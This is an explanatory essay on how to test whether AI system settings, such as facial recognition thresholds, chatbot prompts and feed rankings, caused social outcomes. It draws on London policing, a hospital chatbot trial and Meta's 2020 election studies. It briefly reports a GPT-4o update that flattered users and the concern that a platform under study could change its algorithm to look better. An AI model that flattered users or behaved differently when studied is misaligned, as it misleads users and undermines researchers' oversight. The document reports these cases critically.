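# Testing whether an AI system's settings caused a social outcome

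## What it means for an AI setting to cause a social outcome

An AI system's setting caused a social outcome if the outcome would have been different under another setting. A setting is any feature of a deployed AI system that somebody can adjust, such as a ranking rule, a price rule, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot (the system prompt), the threshold at which a system refuses a request, or the model version. Whether the system is switched on in a given place also counts as a setting. A social outcome is something that researchers measure in a population outside the system, such as crimes, prices, votes or jobs. When a campaigner says that a social network's ranking rule shifted votes, or a mayor credits a police algorithm with a fall in burglary, each is comparing two ways of running the same system.

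London's Metropolitan Police made a claim of this kind on 12 January 2026. *Violence crackdown drives London's homicide rate to record low* (Metropolitan Police, 2026) reported 97 homicides in the city in 2025, down from 109 in 2024, and the lowest rate per head on record. It credited 1,000 extra arrests a month, operations against gangs, youth prevention work, and technology such as live facial recognition. The trade site Biometric Update ran the story as *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* (2026). The commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, was vaguer in an interview, *London Metropolitan Police Commissioner Sir Mark Rowley on crime reduction strategies* (Wexler, 2026). When asked about the total, he named the force's skill at solving murders, its pressure on organised crime and drug violence, and "day-to-day innovation". He discussed facial recognition only when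 Wexler asked about it, and then as a way of identifying and arresting suspects.

The cameras would have "contributed" even if they prevented only one murder. Anyone deciding whether to buy more cameras needs to know roughly how many murders they prevented and how that number could be determined.

### The causal chain

In live facial recognition, cameras on a van or lamppost scan the street, and software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores its similarity to every face on a watchlist of wanted people and people under court orders. If a score passes a threshold, a nearby officer gets an alert, looks at the match and decides whether to stop the person. The Metropolitan Police publishes some of its settings. Its log *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) repeatedly lists a threshold of 0.64, while the watchlist grew from about 16,800 entries in early January to more than 18,000 by the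 summer.

Suppose the force lengthens the watchlist. That change can affect the murder count only through a chain of events. The system raises more alerts, so more people on the street meet an officer. Some of those people, or others who hear about it, then act differently, and enough do so to change the city's total. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar diagram, borrowed from the evaluation of social programmes, to connect an organisation's resources and activities with its ultimate goals.

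The chain can break at any point, including the start, where the system may fail to find the people it was built to find. Liu and colleagues cite a hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that raised alerts on 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who had the condition. A camera can also work perfectly and find nobody. On 21 August 2026, the police scanned an estimated 2,953 faces in Shoreditch and got no alerts.

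An alert matters only if somebody acts on it. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. London's police do act on alerts. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) reports 1,130 arrests in 2025 and 925 people whom officers stopped and then let go. Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly and wants the police to give up the technology, but the figures are of the kind the police themselves report, and Rowley's are nearly the same.

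An arrest prevents a murder only if the person would otherwise have killed someone and the police would not have caught them soon anyway. Garbett notes that theft and related offences were the most common reason for a facial recognition arrest, followed by breaches of court orders. The Metropolitan Police stresses a different part of the same caseload. In *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), it reported 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, more than a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls. Some of those people might well have gone on to kill, but nobody has published an estimate of how many.

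Finally, the effects must be large enough to show up across a city. Rowley said facial recognition led to 1,135 arrests in 2025. The force says it makes 1,000 extra arrests every month, or about 12,000 a year. Even if every camera arrest was extra, the cameras accounted for fewer than one in ten of these.

### The counterfactual

Every link in the chain involves comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people or places under the other setting. Statisticians represent this by giving each person or place two potential outcomes, one for each setting. The table shows both outcomes for four invented high streets over six months.

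| High street | Violent offences with cameras | Violent offences without cameras |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 (observed) | 100 |
| B | 72 (observed) | 80 |
| C | 45 | 50 (observed) |
| D | 36 | 40 (observed) |

The causal effect on street A is 90 minus 100, or 10 fewer offences. Across the four streets, the cameras prevent an average of 6.75 offences. In practice, we can observe only one of the two numbers in each row. The police put cameras on A and B, so the numbers for A and B without cameras are unknown, as are those for C and D with them. The observed average is 81 offences on the streets with cameras and 45 on the streets without. An analyst who compares these averages would conclude that cameras cause 36 extra violent offences per street, even though they reduce offences on every street in the table.

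The second column also needs to be chosen carefully. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do if it had no predictive model, and it would usually do something. A facial recognition van arrives with a team of officers. Without the van, those officers would probably patrol the same street, and Rowley says that ordinary stop and search in crime hotspots suppresses crime. The van and its team may therefore have a large effect compared with an empty street, while the software may have only a small effect compared with the same team on foot. Garbett asked how many officers attend the deployments, and the force declined to give a number.

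### Confounding, selection and reverse causation

A confounder is something that influences both which setting was in force and the outcome. When the Metropolitan Police reorganised in 2025, it planned to increase facial recognition deployments from four a week to as many as ten. According to Computer Weekly's *Met Police to double facial recognition use amid budget cuts*, the same plan cut 1,700 officers and staff and sent 90 additional officers to high-crime areas. If violence then fell in those areas, the extra officers would be as likely a cause as the extra facial recognition. As part of wider bail reform, many American courts adopted algorithms that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. New Jersey's 2017 reform, for example, all but abolished cash bail and required judges to consider a risk score. Liu and colleagues conclude that the effects of such scores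 are difficult to separate from those of the reforms.

Comparing a place with its own past has a related problem, because other things also change over time. Homicide was falling outside London too. The Independent reported 518 homicides across England and Wales in the year to June 2025, the lowest figure since the current method of recording began in 2003. In the United States, Lopez and Boxerman (2026), in *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities*, expect the 2025 homicide rate to be the lowest since at least 1900 and see "no single or easy explanation". The causes of these wider declines may account for much of London's.

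Selection means that the people or places that get a setting already differed from the rest. If a chatbot company offers an optional companion mode and lonely people are the ones who switch it on, the people using it will be lonelier than others even if the mode does nothing or helps a little. In London, police policy makes selection almost certain because most deployments go to hotspots, which the policy defines as small areas where the crime rate, or the speed at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for that part of the city.

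Places chosen at a bad moment also tend to improve without help, because the bad moment was partly due to chance. This effect, called regression to the mean, bears directly on the best-known local result. In *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026), the Metropolitan Police reported that crime fell by 10.5% around the new fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, compared with the same six months a year earlier. The force had picked Croydon partly because it was a hotspot, and it gave no figure for any similar area without the cameras. Within months, Rowley cited Croydon, where he said the cameras were "cutting crime", to support the fixed cameras for the West End that the force announced in *Met to announce ambitious plans to scale drones, LFR and AI*.

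Reverse causation occurs when the outcome drives the setting. Suppose a company sees reports of people using its chatbot to write scam emails and tightens its refusal threshold in response. Scams keep rising for a while because the tighter threshold stops only some of them. A chart would then show strict settings alongside high fraud, and a careless reader could conclude that the strict setting caused the fraud. The same problem arises when a hotspot rule sends cameras wherever crime is rising. This can make useful cameras look harmful, but regression to the mean can also make useless ones look effective, and an observer who sees only the totals cannot tell which error is larger.

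### Random assignment and the size of chance

Random assignment deals with all of these at once. If streets are chosen for cameras by coin flip, neither past crime nor the police's hopes can influence the choice, so the two groups differ only by chance and by the cameras.

Even with random assignment, a single comparison can be far from the true effect by chance. There are six ways to choose which two of the four streets in the table get cameras, and they give estimated effects of +36, +7.5, −2, −11.5, −21 and −49.5 offences. Random assignment gives the right answer in the sense that these six estimates average exactly −6.75, the true effect.

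The standard deviation measures this scatter. It is roughly the typical distance of a set of numbers from their average (precisely, the square root of the average squared distance). The six estimates have a standard deviation of 26, about four times the effect they are meant to detect. Researchers also express effects in standard deviations of the outcome, so that they can compare effects on offences with effects on votes or wages. Offences on the four streets without cameras have a standard deviation of about 24, so a cut of 6.75 is an effect of 0.28 standard deviations.

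The estimate varies less when the study includes more streets. With 400 streets of the same mix, half of them with cameras, its standard deviation drops to about 2.3. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard deviations on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. With 400 streets, an estimate of −6.75 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −11 to −2, which excludes zero.

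The fall of 12 murders could also easily be due to chance. Murders are rare and mostly unconnected, so the standard deviation of a yearly count is about its square root, or about 10 for a year with 109 murders. For the difference between two such years it is about 14, which gives a confidence interval from a fall of about 40 to a rise of about 16. Violence in London probably did decline, since incidents causing injury fell by a fifth over the same year, and there are far too many of those for chance to explain the drop. But the murder total by itself is weak evidence about the effect of anything that changed between 2024 and 2025. It was the lowest since 2014, two years before the force first tried the cameras. Camera deployments rose sharply in 2024, from 23 to 180, but only to 231 in 2025.

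National statisticians face the same problem with much larger numbers. In *Crime in England and Wales*, the Office for National Statistics estimated 9.7 million crimes against people and households in the year to June 2026, up from about 9.3 million, but reported no statistically significant change. The estimates come from a survey, and sampling could have produced the gap of 400,000.

In experiments on AI settings, people do not always use the setting that researchers assign to them. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned a setting, whether or not the person used it. Suppose a job-matching tool raises a client's chance of work by 10 percentage points when the caseworker follows it, and one caseworker in ten does. The intention-to-treat effect is then 1 point. Looking only at the caseworkers who followed the tool can reintroduce selection bias, because they may be more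 diligent than the others.

Without an experiment, a placebo test is often the best check. The analyst runs the same calculation where no effect can exist. For Croydon, the analyst could compute the same year-on-year change for hotspots in towns that had no facial recognition. If crime in those places also typically fell by 10%, the Croydon figure is not evidence that the cameras reduced crime.

The Metropolitan Police has had another of its programmes tested more strictly than the cameras. Rowley told Wexler that two professors had evaluated its programme targeting the 100 most dangerous predators of women, using something like a randomised trial, and found that it roughly halved the harm those men caused.

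### How this differs from a drug trial

An AI setting is often harder to test in a randomised trial than a pill. One patient's tablet rarely changes another patient's blood pressure, but the effects of an AI setting often spread from one person or place to another. In the Croydon pilot, 39% of the offences behind the arrests had taken place outside Croydon, so the cameras may have lowered crime in the areas an analyst would choose for comparison. Offenders who expect a camera may also stay at home or move to a street with no van.

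Many AI systems learn from the people who use them, so unlike a pill, they can change during a trial. If a company tests a new feed on half its users but trains one ranking model on everybody's clicks, the test group's behaviour gradually changes what the comparison group sees, and the measured difference between the groups shrinks.

Settings also change, sometimes without notice. The London police compile a new watchlist no more than 24 hours before each deployment. The one for central Croydon on 11 March 2026 had 14,874 entries, and the one for nearby Thornton Heath a day later had 17,253. The force publishes these figures in its log, but a company can rewrite a chatbot's system prompt without telling anyone. A researcher who thinks she is comparing two versions of the model may then be comparing four.

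## State the claim so that evidence could refute it

No study could refute the statement that facial recognition contributed to London's fall in homicides, because no study could rule out that the cameras prevented one murder. A claim that evidence could refute names five things:

1. The setting and the alternative, such as a facial recognition van and the same officers on foot.
2. The people or places, such as crime hotspots in Croydon or adults who use a chatbot every day.
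3. The outcome and the way researchers measure it.
4. The period.
5. How many other people or places have the setting at the same time.

A claim is easier to refute if it states the size of the effect. If a good study puts the change in violent offences between a 4% fall and a 3% rise, it refutes the claim that the Croydon cameras cut them by at least 10%. The same study doesn't refute the claim that the cameras "contributed" to a fall, because a 1% fall is still possible.

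*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives reviewers a sentence with blanks for the population, the AI access that researchers assigned, the size of the change and its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period. A claim that does not fit the sentence usually goes further than its evidence. The sentence has no blank for how many other people have the setting, because the guidelines concern trials of how individuals perform with AI. The effect of a setting on a social outcome can depend on that number. For example, an AI-written cover letter may help a job applicant while few rivals have one, but not once they all do.

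The choice of measure can also determine the answer. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Its scores looked equally accurate for Black and white patients when measured against costs but not when measured against health needs, because Black patients faced barriers to care and so cost less than white patients who were just as ill. Arrests are a similarly poor measure of crime in London, since more cameras produce more arrests whether or not crime has changed.

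### Three versions of one claim

"The chatbot makes people more extreme" could mean any of the following.

| | Access claim | Prompt claim | Nationwide claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting and alternative | A free account, against no free account | A system prompt to agree with users, against one to raise counterarguments | The chatbot on sale, against a ban |
| People or places | Adults who have never used it | Adults who use it daily | A whole country |
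| Outcome and measure | Distance from the midpoint of a 0–100 scale of political opinion | Share who tell a survey that political violence can be justified | Vote share of parties that experts class as extreme |
| Period | Six months | Four weeks | Until the next general election |
| How many others have the setting | Few of their friends | 1% of users | Everyone |

The access claim could be false while the prompt claim is true, if most new users ask about recipes and homework but daily users talk about politics. The nationwide claim is about the universal effect, the difference between everyone having the setting and no one having it. It could be true even if the other two are false, for example if extreme parties use the chatbot to write leaflets for people who never use it.

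Changing only the measure can also change whether a claim is true. Suppose a free account moves everyone ten points to the left on the 0–100 scale. Someone who moves from 30 to 20 ends up 30 points from the midpoint instead of 20, and someone who moves from 70 to 60 ends up 10 points from it instead of 20. The average distance has not changed, so the access claim is false, even though the chatbot shifted both people's opinions.

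### Access, use and intensity of use

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointments, and 17% of those patients used it. Access lowered the chance of getting a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the chance of a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%.

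These are intention-to-treat effects, which measure the effect of offering the chatbot. If the offer changed nothing for the 83% who ignored it, the whole 4.6-point drop came from the 17% who took it up, and using the chatbot produced a drop of about 27 points among them (4.6 / 0.17). That estimate applies only to people who use a chatbot when a hospital offers one. In this hospital they were more often young, male, employed and on a first visit. A manager deciding whether to offer the chatbot needs the 4.6-point figure, while the 27-point figure is closer to what a patient inclined to use it would want to know.

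Intensity of use is a separate treatment. Comparing patients who sent twenty messages with those who sent two would reintroduce selection bias, because sicker patients may have more to ask. Researchers would have to randomise something that changes intensity, such as a daily message limit. Intensity matters most for claims of harm. If an update adds 10 points to the depression scores of the 2% of users who talk to a chatbot for hours a day and has no effect on anyone else, the average effect across all users is 0.2 points, which is too small for most studies to detect.

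The hospital experiment also shows how a claim can be broader than the result behind it. Chen and colleagues link the fall in prescriptions to guardrails, the cautious behaviour that developers train into chatbots partly to limit their legal risk. The chatbot attached warnings to about nine in ten mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. That pattern fits the explanation, but the experiment didn't test it, because it compared access to a chatbot with no access. Testing the effect of guardrails would require comparing two chatbots that differed only in their guardrails.

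The result also applies only to the period studied and to the number of patients using the chatbot at the time. In the months after the experiment, some of the extra testing persisted (1.6 points), but the drop in prescribing faded. Chen and colleagues found no sign that doctors began to treat their other patients differently. But only half of the participating doctors' patients had access to the chatbot, and 17% of those used it, so about one patient in twelve had consulted it. Doctors might well change their habits if most patients did.

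### Tools that work through other people

The effect in the hospital also depended on the doctors. It appeared mainly among those who described themselves as open to patients' input, and hardly at all among those who stressed their own authority. When an AI system advises an official directly, a study of the system also measures the official's behaviour. Liu and colleagues therefore argue for evaluating an automated decision tool as a policy change that includes the score, the rules about using it, the staff who see it and the help or penalty that follows.

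Two studies examined the risk scores that American courts use in bail decisions. A Kentucky law required judges to consider such a score, and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless the judge gave a reason. Albright (2019) compared decisions before and after the law and found that judges became more lenient, but unevenly. The short-term gain for white defendants was 30% larger than for Black defendants in the low-risk group and 62% larger in the moderate-risk group. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues (2023) ran a 30-month experiment in which the court computed a score for every case and chance determined whether the judge saw it. Seeing the score made a negligible difference to decisions overall.

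Both findings can be right. In Kentucky, the setting was a score plus a legal instruction, and the alternative was the judges' earlier practice. In Dane County, the setting was showing the judge a score, and the alternative was a judge working without it. The Kentucky comparison is weaker evidence because its result includes the effects of anything else that changed along with the law. But a state considering a law like Kentucky's would learn little from the Dane County experiment, because judges there were free to ignore the score.

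The help people get after being scored matters as much as the score. American unemployment offices predicted how long each person would claim benefits and used the prediction to decide who had to attend re-employment services. Black and colleagues (2003) improved on earlier prediction models, but found that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so better predictions alone would probably not have put more people back in work.

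### Conversations that users help to write

Users influence what a chatbot writes to them, which makes it hard to say what the treatment was. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, describe a chatbot's configuration as a policy, in the computer science sense of a rule π that maps the conversation so far, *H*, to the next reply, π(*H*). The system prompt, the model and any scripted answers are part of the rule. Most chatbots pick their replies partly at random, so in practice π(*H*) is a set of possible replies, each with a probability.

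Fresh and Shin separate several effects that researchers tend to run together:

- The effect of the policy is the difference in outcomes between deploying one configuration and deploying another. Randomly assigning users to configurations is enough to measure it, provided that each configuration stays the same and does not learn from one participant how to answer the next.
- The effect of the opening message compares two greetings. Researchers can measure it by randomising the greeting and keeping the rest of the configuration fixed.
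- The effect of a later message compares two replies that follow exactly the same conversation.
- The effect of the conversation compares one complete exchange with another.

In the main example, a researcher wants to know whether incivility affects people's faith in democratic institutions. She randomly assigns participants to a civil or an uncivil bot. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both get the uncivil bot, which opens both conversations the same way. The therapist calms things down, and the bot follows her lead because chatbots imitate the patterns of human conversation in their training data. The troll replies with an insult, and the exchange gets steadily nastier. Only the troll ends up having an uncivil conversation, even though both were assigned to the uncivil bot.

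Suppose half the participants are like the therapist and score 70 out of 100 on trust in institutions, half are like the troll and score 40, and no conversation changes anyone's score. Each experimental group averages 55, so the experiment correctly finds that the uncivil policy has no effect. But if the researcher then compares polite and rude conversations within the uncivil group, she finds average scores of 70 and 40 and concludes that rudeness lowers trust by 30 points. Although the bots were assigned at random, the participants' own characters determined how rude the conversations became.

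Suppose the uncivil policy lowered average trust by 4 points. That would be the effect of the policy, which differs from the effect of incivility because people like the therapist met hardly any incivility, and the uncivil instructions may also have made conversations shorter or more emotional. If the policy turned half the conversations uncivil, dividing 4 points by one half, as in the hospital example, would give an effect of 8 points among people like the troll. This calculation works only if the policy affects trust solely through incivility and makes nobody's conversation more civil, and both assumptions are doubtful.

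Fresh and Shin suggest randomising closer to the thing of interest. For example, the software could choose at random between a civil and an uncivil reply at the fifth turn. The result would apply only to the turns where the software intervened, and even there the same words can mean different things. "I understand your concern" is reassuring after a respectful exchange and patronising after a string of dismissive answers.

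### Using the system's own randomness

Most chatbots already pick their replies partly at random, so researchers may not need to add any randomness. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) shows how to use the existing randomness. For each user, the analyst records what the system showed, one alternative it could have shown, and the relative probability of the two.

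The running example is a language model that writes loan pitches tailored to individual lenders. Suppose the model writes two pitches for each of 1,000 lenders and sends each lender one of the two at random. The analyst wants to know whether concrete pitches win more approvals than vague ones. The figures below are invented.

| Pitches the model wrote | Lenders | Approvals after a concrete pitch | Approvals after a vague pitch |
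|---|---|---|---|
| Both concrete | 400 | 240 of 400 | none sent |
| One of each | 200 | 45 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Both vague | 400 | none sent | 80 of 400 |
| All | 1,000 | 285 of 500 (57%) | 120 of 500 (24%) |

In the bottom row, concreteness appears to add 33 points, mostly because the model writes concrete pitches for lenders who like detail and approve more loans anyway. The 200 lenders who could have received either kind of pitch got one at random, and among them the difference is 5 points. If the system sends one kind more often, the analyst gives extra weight to the rarer cases.

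The method works only if the choice within each pair is random, with known or measurable probabilities. Some companies' models output the probability of each reply. Otherwise the analyst can rerun the model on the same input and count how often it produces a concrete pitch, using the same model version, prompt and temperature (the setting that controls how much the replies vary). Athey and colleagues propose checking the reruns against the real pitches. In cases where the reruns give a concrete pitch 70% of the time, about 70% of the real lenders should have received one. They also describe a placebo test that uses the pitch each lender did not see. That pitch cannot affect the decision, so if its concreteness still predicts approval, the system is matching pitches to lenders and a simple comparison will be misleading.

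The 5 points are the difference between sending the concrete pitch and sending the vague one when the model has written one of each. They are not the effect of concreteness alone, because concrete pitches may also tell more stories or make the lender feel guiltier. A company that told its model to be more concrete would probably get those features too, so the combined effect is useful to the company. A psychologist testing a theory about concreteness would need the effect of concreteness alone.

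The same approach could work for a reply in the middle of a chat. The main practical obstacle is that hardly any two conversations have the same history, so an analyst cannot find matching pairs of users. The analyst can instead compare two replies the model could have given to the same history, as long as the analyst has all the information the model had, including any stored notes about the user.

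Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, adjust a model's internal representations so that its text has more or less of one feature, then correct statistically for other information in the text. They found that estimates of the feature's effect were significantly biased without this correction.

These methods suit outcomes that researchers can record for each user and connect to a particular reply, such as a loan approval. Election results and crime rates build up over many people and many replies, so a testable claim about them will usually concern access to the system or its whole configuration.

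## Establish what changed, when and for whom

Researchers can test a claim about a system's whole configuration only if they know what the configuration was, when it changed and who had it. Companies rarely publish this information. Without it, even a large randomised experiment can compare conditions other than the intended ones, as happened with a study of Facebook's feed.

### The Facebook feed experiment

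In 2020, Meta worked with outside academics on a series of studies of that year's American presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the study that tested feed ranking. Meta recruited participants in August 2020 through survey invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. About 23,000 adults in the United States took part on Facebook, and a parallel experiment ran on Instagram. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first (a chronological feed), while the control group kept the feed ranked by Meta's algorithm.

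The chronological feed changed what people saw and how long they stayed. People given that feed spent much less time on both platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) gives figures for Facebook. Posts from sources that shared the user's politics made up 48.1% of the chronological feed and 53.7% of the algorithmic one. Posts from the other political side made up 18.7% and 20.7%, respectively. The chronological feed also had nearly half as much uncivil content, but its share of content from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher.

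After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how far apart they stood on policy, how much they disliked the other party, how much they knew about politics or whether they voted. They concluded that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of growing polarisation, but noted that three months may be too short and that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds Meta's algorithm had ranked.

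### A control group that changed midway

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta changed the algorithmic feed while Guess and colleagues' experiment was running. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary emergency ("break-glass") changes intended to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. So for part of the three months, the control group had an emergency version of the algorithm that Meta later withdrew.

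To see how much this mattered, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta that counts how often Facebook users viewed links to news sites. They sorted more than a thousand news sources by published ratings of their reliability. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the untrustworthy share of news views fell by around 24%. In the original experiment, the untrustworthy share had been 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. (This is equivalent to the "more than two-thirds higher" figure, since 1 / 0.591 is about 1.69.) Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the temporary changes may explain a considerable part of that gap.

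By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could account for between a fifth and a half of the gap between the two feeds. This assumes that 10% of the chronological feed and 5.9% of the algorithmic feed came from untrustworthy sources, a gap of 41%. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic figure by 24% for the whole experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown 7.8% (5.9 / 0.76), a gap of 22%. But the fall began on 3 November, which leaves only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the cut applied on those days alone, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 6.8%, a gap of 32%. In both cases, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

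The assumptions are generous, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The two studies defined untrustworthy content differently: one rated news sites, while the other counted any post by a user with two or more reports. Bagchi and colleagues' result was similar with a second set of ratings. The fall and the experiment overlapped only partly in time. They also note that a surge in election misinformation might have increased the drop they estimated. If false stories peaked just before polling day, for example, part of the fall would be a return to normal. The 24% also comes from comparing Facebook with its own past, so it has all the weaknesses of such comparisons.

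Random assignment still made the groups alike at the start, so the study gives a fair estimate of the difference between a chronological feed and whatever Meta was running that autumn. That estimate is a poor guide to the difference between a chronological feed and Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary month. The same doubt applies to the findings on attitudes, although nobody has shown that the emergency changes affected what people believed. If they moderated the control group's attitudes, a comparison with the ordinary algorithm might have found an effect where this one found none.

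Guess and colleagues had already written in their paper that results might differ if the alternative had been another ranking system. That caveat is useful to readers who want to apply the result to another algorithm, but they would not learn from it that the algorithm in the study changed partway through. In a dispute with Sandra González-Bailón, who led another study in the project, her critics complain in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

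Anyone with the original data could settle much of this by calculating the gap between the groups separately for the days before and after 3 November. Because the groups were randomly assigned in both periods, a gap that widened sharply after that date would point to the emergency changes. A finer breakdown would need a list of what Meta did on each day, because demoting posts has no effect on a feed sorted by time, while deleting them affects both groups. According to Bagchi and colleagues, the public does not know the exact timing or effects of most of the 63 changes. Guess and colleagues preregistered their study by publishing their plan before running it, but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company that knows it is being studied could change its algorithm to look better.

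### How dates and descriptions go wrong

Most researchers have less information than Guess and colleagues did. They often start from a news report that a setting changed in a certain week and compare the weeks before with the weeks after. In the invented example below, a new ranking rule raises harassment reports from 40 to 48 per 100,000 users a week. The analyst believes that everyone got the rule at the start of week 5.

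| What actually happened | Reports, weeks 1–4 | Reports, weeks 5–8 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone got the rule in week 5 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 48, 48, 48, 48 | +8 |
| A further quarter of users got it each week from week 5 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 42, 44, 46, 48 | +5 |
| A quarter of users already had it in a company test | 42, 42, 42, 42 | 48, 48, 48, 48 | +6 |
| The company announced it in week 5 and switched it on in week 7 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 48, 48 | +4 |
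| The same update added a warning label that cuts reports by 4 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 44, 44, 44, 44 | +4 |
| A silent model update added 4 reports from week 3 | 40, 40, 44, 44 | 52, 52, 52, 52 | +10 |

When a company releases a rule gradually, the outcome may change gradually too, rather than all at once as the analyst expected. If the company discloses what share of users had the rule each week, the analyst can divide the change in the outcome by that share, as in the hospital example. In week 5, a quarter of users had the rule and reports rose by 2, so the estimated effect is 2 / 0.25 = 8. This assumes that the rule didn't affect users who didn't have it, and that the first users to get it were typical. The first users are often not typical, because companies often start with employees, paying customers or one small country.

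Companies also test changes on a small share of users before launch, as the petition site Change.org did with its AI writing tool. Counting these users in the "before" period makes the effect look smaller. Such a test is hard to detect in the average outcome but may be visible in data on individual users, because a minority will already be getting a visibly different product before the launch date.

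When a company announces a change before making it, the outcome stays flat at first and then jumps. If people react to the announcement, for example by leaving the platform, the outcome may change before the system does. Both patterns look like a slow effect of the setting, so an analyst should check the system's behaviour before inventing a reason for the delay.

The problem in the fifth row is the hardest to catch. A single update often contains several changes, and the data show one clean step that is the wrong size for the change being studied. Analyzing the outcome alone cannot split the 4 into +8 and −4. The analyst needs a group that got only one of the two changes, or must make the claim about the whole update instead.

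The silent update in the last row leaves an extra step in the "before" period, which an analyst will see by plotting the weekly figures but miss by comparing only the before and after averages. If the update had arrived in week 5, the analyst could not have separated its effect from the ranking rule's.

One simple safeguard is to leave out the weeks in doubt. Comparing weeks 1–4 with week 8 alone gives the correct answer of 8 for both the gradual release and the late switch-on. This leaves less data and doesn't address a company test or a bundled change. Analysts can also repeat the calculation with the earliest and latest plausible dates. If the conclusion holds for only one of them, it depends on an unconfirmed date.

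### Reconstructing a change from outside

The records that companies publish are the easiest to use. Anthropic posts dated versions of the system prompt for its Claude chatbot apps, and xAI began posting the prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised edit had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Comparing two dated prompts shows which instructions changed, but not whether the underlying model also changed or whether some users were in a test with a different prompt. Release notes can leave out the change that matters, as OpenAI's did when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

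The second method is a repeated audit, in which researchers send a system the same queries on a schedule and record how its answers change. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot the same 200 borderline requests every day, worded identically and from new accounts, and the chatbot refuses about 30% of them. Chance alone gives the daily refusal rate a standard deviation of at most about 3 percentage points, so a jump to 45% from one day to the next is probably a real change. A rise to 33% is too small to detect from one day to the next, but the auditor can detect it by comparing the average rate over the two weeks before the change with the average over the two weeks after, because the difference between those averages has a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points.

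Such an audit measures only the topics its queries cover. It has to test the same product the public uses, because companies often run their apps with a system prompt that is absent when developers connect to the model directly. It also needs a placebo test, for which the auditor can send the same queries to a model whose files she has downloaded, so that it cannot change. If that model's refusal rate also appears to jump, the auditor's scoring is at fault, perhaps because the AI model that grades the answers has been updated.

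Auditors study feeds with "sockpuppets", accounts that they control and that scroll like ordinary users. Bekavac, Palmieri and their colleagues recorded every post that Instagram and TikTok delivered to such accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections (*What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, 2026). A sockpuppet's feed shows what the system serves to that account, but the system may treat real people with years of history differently.

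The third method is to look for a structural break, a date on which the pattern in a series of measurements changes. Suppose the chatbot's weekly refusal rates are 30, 32, 29, 31, 44, 46, 45 and 43%. The analyst splits the series at each possible date, averages the rates on each side, and adds up the squared differences between each week's rate and its side's average. The split with the smallest total fits best.

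| Where the analyst splits the series | Total squared distance |
|---|---|
| No split | 402 |
| After week 3 | 155 |
| After week 4 | 10 |
| After week 5 | 155 |

The break is between weeks 4 and 5. Because the analyst tried every date and kept the best, she would find some apparent break even in random figures. To check for this, she can shuffle the eight figures repeatedly and rerun the search each time. A split as clean as this one turns up in 2 of every 70 orders, or about 3%. Shuffling assumes that each week is independent of the last, so the test is too lenient for a series that drifts.

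The analyst should date the change from a break in the system's behaviour, such as its refusals or its ranking, and never from a break in the social outcome. If she picks the week in which fraud jumped and then tests whether fraud was higher afterwards, she will find that it was, whatever the cause. A study of German petrol stations, for example, used breaks in how each station changed its prices to infer when it had adopted pricing software, and then examined what happened to profit margins.

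### What researchers can obtain in late 2026

Outside researchers have lost several of the tools they used for this work. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Bagchi and colleagues reported in 2024 that Facebook had not updated the dataset behind their criticism since 2022, so nobody could repeat their check on a more recent election. A British taskforce on access to platform data reported in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

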